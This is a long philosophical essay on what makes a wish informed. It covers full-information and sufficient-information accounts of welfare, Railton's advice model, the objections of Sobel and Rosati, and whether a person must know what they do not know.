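# What makes a person's wishes informed, and whether they must know what they do not know

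## The problem of wishes formed in ignorance

In ethics, an informed wish is a desire or preference based on an adequate grasp of the relevant facts. Philosophers and economists use the idea to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. It also matters when one person has to act on another's behalf, especially in hospitals, because a patient's consent seems to mean little if the patient had no idea what they were agreeing to. Almost everyone accepts that bad information can undermine a wish, but they agree far less about how much a person has to know for a wish to be informed, and whether the person has to know what they do not know.

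### Getting what one wants

The idea matters most to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, the view that a person is well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, contrasts the theory with two rivals. Mental-state theories hold that welfare consists of experiences such as pleasure or happiness, while objective-list theories hold that goods like health, education and friendship make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Many philosophers speak of desires instead of preferences and call the view the desire-fulfilment theory. A wish, in the broad sense, is any desire or preference, whether or not the person acts on it.

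"Satisfaction" has a thin meaning here. A wish counts as satisfied once the state of affairs wished for comes about, and the person need not feel anything. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the simplest version of the theory a form that one can write down. Each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare an amount equal to the desire's intensity, each frustrated desire takes away an amount equal to its intensity, and the welfare in a life is the total:

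welfare = (sum of the intensities of satisfied desires) − (sum of the intensities of frustrated desires)

Nothing in this sum refers to what the person knows.

The desire-fulfillment theory of well-being has several attractions. Heathwood (2014) points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things she does not care about and never will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes the theory's current dominance to welfare economics. Pleasures and pains are in people's heads and hard to measure, but economists could observe people's choices and use them to rank what people prefer. The theory also draws support from the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user whatever experiences they most value. A user who wants to write a great novel only seems to write one, so the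 desire goes unfulfilled however good the experience feels. The theory can therefore explain why many people would refuse to plug in.

The trouble is that people want things they would not want if they knew more. In a case that Heathwood's 2005 paper discusses, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, unaware that the water is polluted and will make him sick. His 2014 survey has a man longing for a slice of cherry pie who has recently, and without knowing it, developed a severe allergy to cherries. Both men can get exactly what they want and be worse off for it. James Griffin, a philosopher who wrote one of the standard books on well-being, called this kind of objection to relying on actual desires "overwhelming". (Heathwood quotes him in order to disagree.)

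A person's wishes can be misguided even if none of their beliefs are false. The Stanford entry on well-being describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay a monk or leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of what the other two lives would be like. He may have no false beliefs about cooking or gardening, since he has hardly any beliefs about them, yet his life might have gone better outside.

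How serious this problem is depends on how one thinks wishes relate to welfare. Some economists and philosophers treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. Fumagalli cites Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who hold that if people seek their own benefit and judge it well, their preferences will be reliable signs of what is good for them. This view can easily explain the effect of ignorance, which makes people worse judges of their own benefit and so makes their preferences less reliable signs of it. The preference-satisfaction theory makes the stronger claim that being well off consists in getting what one prefers. Its defenders cannot say that the thirsty man misjudged a good that is independent of his preferences, so they must either find a fault in the wish itself or deny that it has one.

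### Ends and means

Desire theorists usually reply by counting only wishes for things people want for their own sake, not for things they want as a means. Heathwood's survey gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel. Her wish came true and did her no good, and the natural explanation is that she never wanted snow for itself. Excluding wishes for means removes many ill-informed wishes, because a wish for a means depends on a belief that the means will work, and that belief may be false.

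The restriction does not remove the problem, because the man with the allergy wants to eat the pie for its own sake. The line between ends and means is also less clear than it looks. Heathwood mentions a father who hopes to see top marks on his son's report card. Seeing them seems good for the father, even though he may have wanted them only for what they lead to.

Most of what people ask for (a drug, a job, a loan) is a means, so a theory that counts only ends gives these requests no weight of their own. This is a practical problem for anyone who has to deal with other people's wishes. The preferences economists study, however, commonly include preferences for means. Fumagalli reports Hausman's distinction between "basic" preferences, which do not depend on a person's beliefs about what the available options are like and what will follow from them, and "non-basic" preferences, which do.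 Missing information most obviously damages non-basic preferences, but the pie example shows that it can also affect a wish for an end.

### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

If some wishes are formed in too much ignorance to count, the theory needs a rule for identifying those that do. Fumagalli divides the versions of the theory by the rule they use. *Actual* preferences are the ones people have in the situation at hand. *Informed* preferences are the ones they can form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options and circumstances. *Ideal* preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Philosophers use the term idealisation for the move from actual wishes to those a person would have under better conditions. The imagined person who has the required information is called the informed counterpart.

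Other writers use these labels differently. The "informed desire theory" in Heathwood's survey appeals to what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts, which is much closer to Fumagalli's ideal preferences than to his informed preferences.

Informed and ideal versions both set two kinds of condition on a preference. Information conditions concern how far it is based on accurate information about the options. Consistency conditions concern how it fits with the person's other preferences. The usual example is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Ideal versions require a preference to meet both kinds of condition fully, while informed versions let it count even when the information behind it is incomplete and the person's preferences are partly inconsistent.

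Critics object to relying on people's actual preferences because these often rest on inaccurate information, shift with the way someone presents the options, and can adapt to bad circumstances until people prefer what harms them. Critics also object to the proposed remedy, which is to ask what a person would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognition. Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli quotes, say that these notions are "inescapably normative". On their view, nobody can apply them without first making a value judgement. Different methods of reconstructing what a person would prefer also select different preferences.

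Fumagalli defends the middle position. He argues that information comes in degrees, and that how much of it a person needs may justifiably vary with the person and the choice. That seems right, since someone choosing a sandwich needs to know less than someone choosing a surgeon. But it leaves open how much information is enough, and whether the person must also realise what is missing. A person can have a lot of accurate information about an option with or without realising this.

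### Three patients

A patient with a painful chronic illness wants a new drug that brings relief within days, but nobody has studied its long-term effects. Suppose there are three versions of her, who differ only in what they think about those effects. The *aware* patient knows that nobody has studied them and wants the drug anyway. The *mistaken* patient wrongly believes that trials showed long-term use to be harmless. The *unaware* patient has never thought about long-term effects.

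Someone is in first-order ignorance about a question when they do not know the answer, whether they have no view or a false one. All three patients are in first-order ignorance about what this drug does to a person over twenty years. This includes the mistaken patient, who would confidently say "nothing bad". Even if she turns out to be right, she does not know the answer, because her confidence rests on trials that never took place.

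The three patients differ in whether they know that they are ignorant. The aware patient has recognised ignorance, which means she knows that she does not know the answer. The other two are in second-order ignorance, because they do not know the answer and do not know that they lack it. The mistaken patient is in error. She holds a false belief, and people in error usually think they know. The unaware patient is in a state of unawareness, which means she has never considered the question or lacks the concepts to ask it.

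| Patient | Her view of the long-term effects | Does she know what they are? | Does she know that she does not know? | Kind of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | Nobody has studied them | No | Yes | Recognised ignorance |
| Mistaken | Trials showed that there is no harm | No | No | Error |
| Unaware | None | No | No | Unawareness |

So the same fact is missing in every row, and only the aware patient knows that she lacks it.

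The table slightly simplifies the example. Nobody can tell any of these women what the drug will do in the long run, but anyone familiar with the research could tell the mistaken patient and the unaware patient that there have been no long-term studies. The aware patient already knows this ordinary fact. Someone who thinks her wish is better than theirs must decide whether that is because she has one more piece of information, or because knowing the limits of one's knowledge matters in some way of its own.

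No one can yet say whether the missing fact is relevant, meaning that it would change the person's wish if they learned and understood it. Learning that the drug is harmless would not change the patient's wish, but learning that it slowly destroys the liver would very likely make her stop wanting it. The aware patient knows there is an open question, but not whether the answer would change her wish.

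A demand for accurate information excludes only the mistaken patient, so it does not separate the aware patient from the unaware one. Both may believe nothing false about the drug, though their information is incomplete. The economist Douglas Bernheim's account of mistaken choice, which Fumagalli draws on, gives a similar result. On this account, a choice is a mistake when it depends on a picture of the options that conflicts with the information available to the person, and when the person would choose something else without that picture. The mistaken patient's picture conflicts with what she could find out, so her choice is a mistake if the truth about the trials would put her off. The aware patient's picture has no such conflict. The unaware patient's picture is incomplete, which is not obviously a conflict, but if she silently takes the drug's safety for granted, she starts to look like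 the mistaken patient.

### What is good for her, what she has agreed to, and what others may do

Even if her wish is uninformed, it does not follow that the drug would be bad for her or that the doctor should refuse it.

Whether the drug is good for the patient depends on what it will do and on what else she wants out of life. If it destroys her liver, it does so in all three versions, including the one in which she is aware.

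Whether she has validly agreed to take it is a question about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the usual account, on which consent is sufficiently informed when a competent person receives full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily. According to the entry, ignorance of side effects does not prevent this when it results purely from the early stage of the science, so the aware patient's consent can be valid. If the mistaken patient got her false belief from a doctor who lied, her consent is defective. If the doctor explained things properly and she misunderstood, opinions differ on whether her consent is valid. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, describe a standard view on which valid consent requires the person to understand the information that the other party has a duty to disclose, and they report that research participants'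 understanding is often poor. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything they should have been told. If the patient is unaware that long-term data are lacking, the first thing to suspect is that her doctor failed to tell her. One legal standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the lack of any long-term data surely qualifies.

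Valid consent does not by itself make a treatment good for the patient. The entry on informed consent finds no theory of well-being on which consenting always makes a patient's life better.

What others may do is a separate question. The same entry describes a competent patient who, because of a simple misunderstanding of the medical facts, refuses a safe operation that would prevent a disability. There is no time to correct him, but current medical practice still forbids strapping him to the bed. A refusal can therefore bind other people even when the person lacks the information that valid consent would require. Others may also be free to decline an impeccable wish. For example, a fully voluntary demand for the next available organ does not entitle a patient to jump the waiting list. Theories of welfare alone cannot settle such cases, since, as the entry on well-being observes, someone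 could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still oppose every kind of paternalistic interference.

The patient's wish for the drug may be good enough for one purpose and not for another, but for each purpose someone is likely to ask whether it is informed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* concludes that a desire theory would have to appeal to informed desires, and then asks, "But 'informed' in what sense?" A philosopher who requires every relevant fact may decide that none of the three versions of the patient has an informed wish. One who requires enough accurate information will probably accept the aware patient's wish and hesitate over the unaware patient's. If an informed wish requires knowing what one does not know, only the aware patient has one. If a wish needs no further justification, the patient's ignorance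 is no reason to discount it in any version.

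## What a person would want with full information

The most demanding standard for an informed wish is that the person knows every relevant fact. On full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of them would want, or would want for the actual person, and the person's actual wishes matter only so far as they match. Many of the best-known moral philosophers of the last 150 years have found this standard attractive, even though nobody has ever been fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options is the one that people fully acquainted with both would prefer. Among those who later developed or endorsed it, he lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton.

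### Why anyone would ask for every fact

Much of the appeal of full-information accounts comes from cases like that of the thirsty man at the polluted river, in which learning a fact would remove a misguided wish. Loeb (1995) criticises these accounts in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, but he grants that such changes look like progress and that the new information seems to be responsible for it. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard, for instance, becomes less keen on the plan after finding out that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

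Information can also create new wishes. Sobel imagines that he has no desire to try pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. His lack of interest hardly shows that pineapple would do him no good. An informed version of him, who knows the taste, would want it.

These examples show why some information matters. A standard that requires all of it avoids setting a lower limit, which would look arbitrary. Suppose a patient's wish for a drug counts once she knows nine-tenths of the relevant facts. The remaining tenth might include the fact that the drug slowly destroys the liver, which would make her give up the wish. That fact matters for the same reason the others do. Unless she knows every relevant fact, someone can object that one more would have changed her mind.

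Sobel also explains why information should matter to a theory on which a person's desires make things good for them. If someone wants an option because they have a false picture of it, in a sense they want the imagined option and not the real one. He compares the full-information test to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, arrive equally hungry each time and taste the flavours in varying orders. These precautions give the person a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and the testers can take them without having a view about which flavour ought to win. Sobel offers this as a reply to David Enoch, who argues that desire theorists have no good reason to idealise desires.

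### Five versions

Sidgwick gave the account its classic wording in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He considered identifying a person's good with what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The person must know the consequences of every course of action open to them. They must also fully imagine these consequences when choosing, since someone can know that a hangover will follow without imagining how bad it will feel. Sidgwick found this account intelligible but not fully satisfactory, because he believed that the idea of one's good also includes a dictate of reason, which a forecast of desires does not supply.

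In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls adopted Sidgwick's idea and applied it to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is determined by the plan they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. Someone who does the best they can with the information they have follows a "subjectively" rational plan, even if a different plan would serve their real good better. Rawls added that it is rational to stop deliberating once further thought is unlikely to be worth the effort.

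Harsanyi, an economist, distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. His definition doesn't require vivid imagination, as Sidgwick's does, and relies on careful reasoning instead. Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He thought this was compatible with appealing to true preferences, since those still belong to the person.

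In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He took the idea from the psychology of learning. A child who was knocked over by a dog may grow up averse to all dogs, and repeated, vivid thoughts of harmless dogs might extinguish the aversion. Information is relevant if it would affect the desire, but Brandt's version, unlike the others, includes only available information, roughly the accepted science of the person's day and whatever publicly accessible evidence supports.

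Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets no such limit. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete factual information about himself and his circumstances, including the laws of nature that govern them. Railton calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, whereas the simpler versions ask what the informed person wants for himself.

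### Why the counterpart gives advice

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, knows this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want to want clear liquids, and not milk, if he were in Lonnie's place.

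Nothing in the story requires Lonnie-Plus to be dehydrated himself, so if he reported what he would like to drink, his answer might be useless to Lonnie. More generally, making someone fully informed changes them, and some of what is good for a person depends on the features that the change removes.

A patient who wants a drug with unknown long-term effects would benefit from finding out what they are. A fully informed version of her already knows, so she has no wish to find out. If something were good for a person only when their fully informed version wanted it for herself, learning more about the drug would not be good for the patient. That is an odd result for a theory that starts from the harm ignorance does. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, a name Robert Shope introduced in 1978. Someone commits it by explaining something about an actual situation in terms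 of what would happen under a certain condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being explained.

The fallacy also leads us to count things as good for a person when they are not. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and enjoys proving hard theorems. The labourer would learn little about how to live well from the counterpart's desire to work on difficult problems.

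The difference between the two formulas is small on paper:

- Simple version: X is good for A if and only if A+ would want X.
- Railton's version: X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's place.

Under the second formula, the patient's fully informed counterpart can want her to look for the missing data, and the labourer's need not want him to do mathematics. Philosophers often call this formula the advice model. Railton sums up a person's good as roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

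The second formula still has a problem, because wanting a thing can be bad for a person even when getting it would be good for her. An insomniac who badly wants to sleep may lie awake because she wants it so much. Her counterpart might wish that she would stop wanting sleep, although sleep would be good for her. Railton partly allows for this, since he says the counterpart considers what the actual person should "seek" as well as what they should want. It would be simpler to ask what the counterpart would want to happen to the person.

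### Why awareness drops out

A fully informed counterpart of a person lacks no relevant information, and therefore cannot be unaware of lacking any. Railton, who calls this counterpart A+, says explicitly that A+ knows there is no more information to be had. So whether a wish counts does not depend on whether the actual person knows what they are missing.

With full information, the aware patient would get the answer to a question she already had, the mistaken patient would learn that trials had not shown the drug to be safe, and the unaware patient would learn both the question and the answer. Because the three patients were otherwise alike, they would then have the same knowledge and wishes, and their fully informed counterparts would have the same reasons to recommend the drug or advise against it. So all three patients want something that is good for them if the drug is harmless, and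 probably none of them does if it destroys the liver.

Railton contrasts Lonnie with Tad, a second traveller in the same condition who wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Tad may know that he is dehydrated and how to treat it, or he may just happen to want the right drink. Understanding helps explain how someone like Tad comes to want what is good for him, but the drink is just as good for him if he wants it only by luck.

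A patient's wish is no more informed because she is aware of a gap in her knowledge, but her awareness can still matter as a fact about her circumstances, because of its effects. If the aware patient would lie awake worrying about the drug's long-term effects, the drug will do her less good than it does the unaware patient, and an informed adviser would take this into account. The adviser might also want the unaware patient to discover the gap so that she can ask about it.

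In Brandt's version, the counterpart does not know what the drug does over twenty years, because no scientist of the patient's day knows. But she does know that there have been no long-term studies, because anyone can find that out. Brandt's procedure would therefore give the mistaken patient and the unaware patient the same knowledge as the aware one, removing their second-order ignorance but not their first-order ignorance. It cannot remove even second-order ignorance about a question that science has never raised, such as whether the drug might affect the patient's grandchildren. Tying a person's good to available information also means that what is good for the patient could change when a laboratory publishes its results, even though the drug's effects have not changed.

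Railton's version avoids this oddity, but it does little to help the patient discover her own good. He observes that people usually begin to doubt a desire because they feel they know too little, or suspect they have not thought properly about what they know. The aware patient can have such doubts about the drug, but nothing prompts them in the unaware patient, who needs them at least as much.

People can sometimes correct their wishes without noticing any gap in their knowledge. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) explains Railton's view through the case of Lonnie, who is dehydrated. He may happen to drink clear liquids, feel better and gradually come to want them whenever he is ill in the same way. Such trial and error works well for dehydration but badly for a drug whose harm appears after twenty years, when the patient can no longer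 benefit from the lesson. Second-order ignorance is therefore a serious obstacle to finding out what is good for oneself, even on a theory that does not include it in the definition of a person's good.

### How facts change a wish

All these versions assume that there is a single wish a person would have after taking in all the facts. Velleman (1988) challenged this assumption in a paper on Brandt's definition of "good".

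A person always receives facts in some form, and the form can affect what she wants. Suppose that a drug damages the liver in one patient out of twenty. A patient could learn this from a table of figures or from pictures of a damaged liver. She could be told that nineteen patients in twenty are unharmed, or that one in twenty is harmed. All of these are accurate, but the pictures may put her off the drug when the table does not. The facts do not determine which form she should see, so there may be no single thing that she would want "given the facts".

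Brandt anticipated part of the problem by ruling out cognitive psychotherapy that works through the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, or rewards and punishments. These rules exclude a pushy salesman, but they give no basis for choosing between a table and a photograph when both are accurate. Nor does his requirement of vividness, because a person can picture nineteen healthy patients as vividly as one sick one.

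Even if the patient were shown every fact in every form, she would have to see the forms in some order, and the most gruesome or the most recent might dominate the rest. A defender would do better to accept a limited amount of indeterminacy. The account would then give a clear answer if the patient's wish stays the same under every accurate presentation, and may give more than one if it varies. Railton already allows that A+ could find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several lives would be equally good for the person, and he sees no problem in that. This is believable for a choice between two pleasant careers, but harder to believe about the liver, since whether losing it would be bad for the patient does not seem to depend on whether she saw a photograph.

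Accounts that require less than full information have the same difficulty, because even a doctor who tells a patient only three facts has to decide how to present them.

Loeb raises a related doubt about how facts change desires. Learning that the river is polluted gives the thirsty man a reason to change his mind. But exposing someone to a fact is a causal process, and it can change a desire without giving any reason to change it. Imagine a man who wants a knee replacement so that he can walk without pain. In the spirit of Brandt's test, he watches a hundred vivid recordings of the operation, with the saws and the blood. By the end he feels sick at the thought of it and no longer wants a new knee. The change in his desire does not look like progress, because everything he has learned about surgery is true but none of it counts against an operation he would have slept through.

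*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, makes a similar complaint, that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. It argues that his procedure can at best separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, and a healthy desire need not be rational. Brandt's defence was that his test stays in touch with reality, since it counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually weaken it. The chapter replies that Brandt cannot claim this, because what *would* happen under such exposure is as hypothetical as anything else one can conceive of. But a claim about what would happen can still state a real fact, as it does when we say that salt would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it there. The trouble with Brandt's defence is that the recordings really would weaken the man's desire for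 a new knee, and that does not show that the change would be an improvement.

Sobel's explanation of why information matters suggests a better answer to Loeb. If facts matter because they give a person a more accurate picture of an option, a change of desire should count only when it comes from that picture. The man already understood what life with a new knee would be like, and his nausea is not a response to that. But someone would have to decide which responses are to the option itself and which are side effects of learning about it. That decision comes close to a judgement about which facts are good reasons for wanting something, and anyone who defines a person's good by their informed desires cannot simply assume such judgements.

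Railton accepts the causal picture more openly. He grants that when a person's desires adjust to their beliefs, the adjustment may be "merely psychological" and not required by reason or logic. He says that naturalistic theories of value start from such psychological facts. This is consistent, but he must then accept the counterpart's wishes however the facts produced them.

Loeb's objection does not depend on the amount of information either. One vivid fact can put someone off an operation for no good reason, so an account that requires only enough information also needs to address how that information affects a person's wishes.

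### Trying out every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that nobody could become fully informed in the way these accounts require. He had accepted that actual desires are often a poor guide to a person's good, and his target was the proposed remedy. (His 2009 paper defends idealisation against Enoch but leaves these earlier problems standing.)

To know which of two lives would be better, a person apparently has to know what each would be like to live, and a written report may not be enough. Shemmer points out that even when someone is choosing a film, a description leaves out the effect the film would have on them. If reports are inadequate, the counterpart has to experience the lives, which she could do in two obvious ways.

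If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who remembers many first kisses from other lives cannot experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. The sheltered orphan who became a monk raises the same problem for a whole life. Part of what his life is like comes from his having known nothing else, so a counterpart who has already been a cook and a gardener cannot experience monastic life as he does.

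To avoid this, she could lose her memory between lives, so that every first kiss would feel like a first. At the end she would recover all her memories and compare the lives. But she has to compare them from some point of view, and none of the lives supplies a neutral one. She may have ranked business low after a life of prayer, and prayer low after a life in business. If the final verdict combines these rankings, the account needs a rule for combining them, which full information does not provide. If the verdict is a new one, it comes from someone who remembers thousands of lives, a point of view no ordinary person has ever had. Sobel worries that she might think the limited person she is supposed to advise would be better off dead, just as a person might now think that they would be better off dead than severely brain-damaged.

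Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's general lesson that idealising people removes limitations that do much to shape their capacity to value things as they do. He compares it with a familiar complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Critics said that such people were too detached from any particular life to make a meaningful choice.

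One reply is that Sobel asks for too much precision. People compare jobs and holidays every day without perfect knowledge of either, and some of their judgements are plainly right. They can know that an afternoon with a good book is better than an afternoon of being beaten up without experiencing both repeatedly. Perhaps an informed counterpart needs only to be good at such comparisons, and some pairs of lives have no exact ranking. This reply defends many ordinary judgements, but it does less to defend the theory, which was supposed to explain what *makes* one life better for a person than another. If the counterpart can be wrong about which life is better, something other than her judgement must make it better.

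Railton can answer this objection without relying on a fully informed counterpart. He holds that Lonnie's interest in clear liquids consists in facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, his tastes and the effects of various drinks. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, wants him to drink clear liquids because of these facts, but his wanting it does not make it good. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the physics of a radioactive sample. That person would judge that a certain rate of decay has a one-in-five chance because that is its chance, and the judgement does not make it so. Railton adds that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, if there were one, could replace the imaginary person. The fact that no one could live every life would then be no more of a problem than the fact that no physicist is perfectly informed.

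Nobody has such a theory, but Railton suggests a way to manage without one, by reaching full information in many small steps. People often know how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing, and a long series of such changes might lead to A+. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference to the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". Sobel's example of the first kiss makes that assumption look doubtful for experiences, because what a person learns from one depends on which others came before it. The assumption is more reasonable for plain facts. It probably does not matter whether Lonnie learns about the milk before or after he learns about the dehydration.

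So the objection is strongest when the counterpart has to know what very different lives are like from the inside. Philosophers now discuss many choices between such lives under the heading of transformative experience. The objection barely affects a choice between two drugs or two ice creams, and accounts that require only a moderate amount of information avoid it there. But even for these accounts, a choice between two lives can raise the problem if the lives are different enough.

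Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, concentrates on choices of this sort, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between developing one's intellect and one's empathy. Each choice would turn the person into someone with different loves, hates, pleasures and pains. Norlin (1995), in a review with the same title as her paper, contrasts this with choosing ice cream, where eating liquorice rather than peach does not change a person's tastes. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or let them die. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they might have no settled personality left to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an adviser leads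 to vexing problems, but not that such an adviser is impossible.

### Whether the counterpart is still the same person

Even if a fully informed counterpart is possible, Rosati doubts that the actual person would have to care about the counterpart's advice. She starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Desire theorists can hardly reject this requirement, since it is a large part of why they look to desires. In *Facts and Values*, a companion to *Moral Realism*, Railton himself says that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating" to them.

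Norlin argues that understanding some facts takes an emotional capacity that a person may lack. She gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, the woman's fully informed counterpart must be able to feel with them, even if the woman herself has very little empathy. Moved by the friends' discomfort, the counterpart wants her to be more tactful. When the woman hears of this, she may shrug and say that the sensitive person giving the advice is not really her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and feels no need to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would love it.

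As Shemmer reports, Rosati grants that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. She does not require the counterpart to be the same person in the ordinary sense. If the woman wants to know why her friends avoid her, for example, the empathetic counterpart can tell her. Rosati still worries that becoming informed may introduce traits that the person would reject, and nothing in the definition of full information prevents this. Beaulieu (1997) defends the accounts by replying that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of what motivates them, so the informed counterpart can consider those ideals. This reply helps when the person has such ideals, but not in the woman's case if she has no wish to become more sensitive.

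In his 2009 paper, Sobel argues that advice does not become alien just because it goes against a person's present desires. Travellers ask local people with similar tastes where to eat, and only a very strange traveller would find the resulting desires threatening. The comparison is good as long as the tastes are similar, but in Rosati's cases learning the facts has changed the adviser's tastes. Norlin notes that whether ordinary people would care about such an adviser's views is partly an empirical question. Railton expects that people who became vividly convinced that they would reject a desire after full reflection would feel that this counted against acting on it. Many people probably would feel that way about the milk, but it is less obvious that a contented monk would feel that way about the monastery.

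*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* takes the disagreement further by arguing that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while they are leading it, so how they would feel about a life they had never led is irrelevant. On this view, the preference of a counterpart who looks at the monk's life from outside would no longer decide which life is better, though she might still help predict how he will feel.

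Even a counterpart who is recognisably the same person needs a standard for giving advice. Shemmer uses an example to show how hard it is to supply one. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire serves John's own goals and has nothing to do with what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, a counterpart with different goals could want things for the actual person that serve only her own goals. Railton recognised a milder form of this problem. He conceded that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires completely, and compared this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures.

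The natural solution, requiring the counterpart to be benevolent, is circular, because benevolence towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and the account was supposed to explain what "good for them" means. Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be reasonable, and that the counterpart must be able, at least in principle, to justify it to someone the actual person has reason to trust. He imagines a counterpart who, on learning all the facts, converts to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, though this would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Shemmer thinks this limits what the convert can justifiably want for that person. The proposal partly restores the role of the actual person's point of view, which the full-information account had set aside. Shemmer does not consider it a complete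 success, because he thinks the resulting account still conflicts with ordinary judgements about well-being.

Zhuang raises a similar problem about the things a person wants for their own sake. In his example, David feels miserable abroad and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. If David's fully informed counterpart recommends the festival because David already loves music, then David's good seems to depend on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If the counterpart recommends it only because the counterpart has come to love music, David has no reason to care. And if outsiders cannot tell what the counterpart would recommend, Zhuang fears that the account relies on unexplained facts about what David finds good. The last problem is the least worrying, since a fact about David can exist even if nobody else can discover it. The second is harder, but full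 information includes how the actual David would respond to the festival. If he would be bored and wish he were back in his room, his counterpart knows this and has no obvious reason to send him.

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to accounts on which the counterpart knows everything there is to know. If "full information" meant everything the person is *capable* of knowing, the counterpart could keep the person's emotional range and would be much less likely to seem a stranger. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an account, because she herself refers to ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free from emotional distress and knows the available information. But facts beyond the person's grasp would no longer count, even if one of them was that the drug destroys the liver.

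## What a person wants when they know enough

People make many good choices while knowing only a small part of what there is to know. Someone who picks a lunch knowing what is in each dish and how hungry they are has an informed wish by ordinary standards, even if they don't know where the flour came from. Sufficient-information accounts use this ordinary standard, on which a wish counts as informed once it rests on enough accurate information, even if that isn't all the information there is.

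This view is attractive partly because the wish can belong to the actual person, or to someone who differs from them only in knowing a few more relevant facts. Nobody has to live thousands of lives or take advice from a stranger. But it is hard to say how much information is enough. Any fixed share of the facts might leave out the one that would change the person's mind, so a defender of the view can't define "enough" by quantity alone.

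### Information that would change nothing

The philosopher Wayne Sumner proposed in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that welfare is "authentic happiness". On this theory, a person is well off when they are happy with their life, provided that their happiness is informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008) explains and criticises the theory in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*. The case of a deceived businessman illustrates the need for information. At the end of his life, he believes that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is sound. He is happy, but not obviously with the life he actually has, because his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner has been embezzling money.

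On Sumner's account, the businessman needs information only about the parts of his life that clearly matter to him, and he has enough when learning more would not make him judge his life better or worse. This answers the worry about treating "enough" as a fixed share of the information, because a patient who lacks a fact that would change her mind does not yet have enough, however much else she knows.

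Sumner's test applies to people's judgements of their lives, but it adapts easily to single wishes. A wish is informed if and only if the person lacks no relevant fact, meaning one that would change the wish if she learned and understood it. The test is counterfactual because it depends on what she would wish if she learned more, not on what she has thought about so far.

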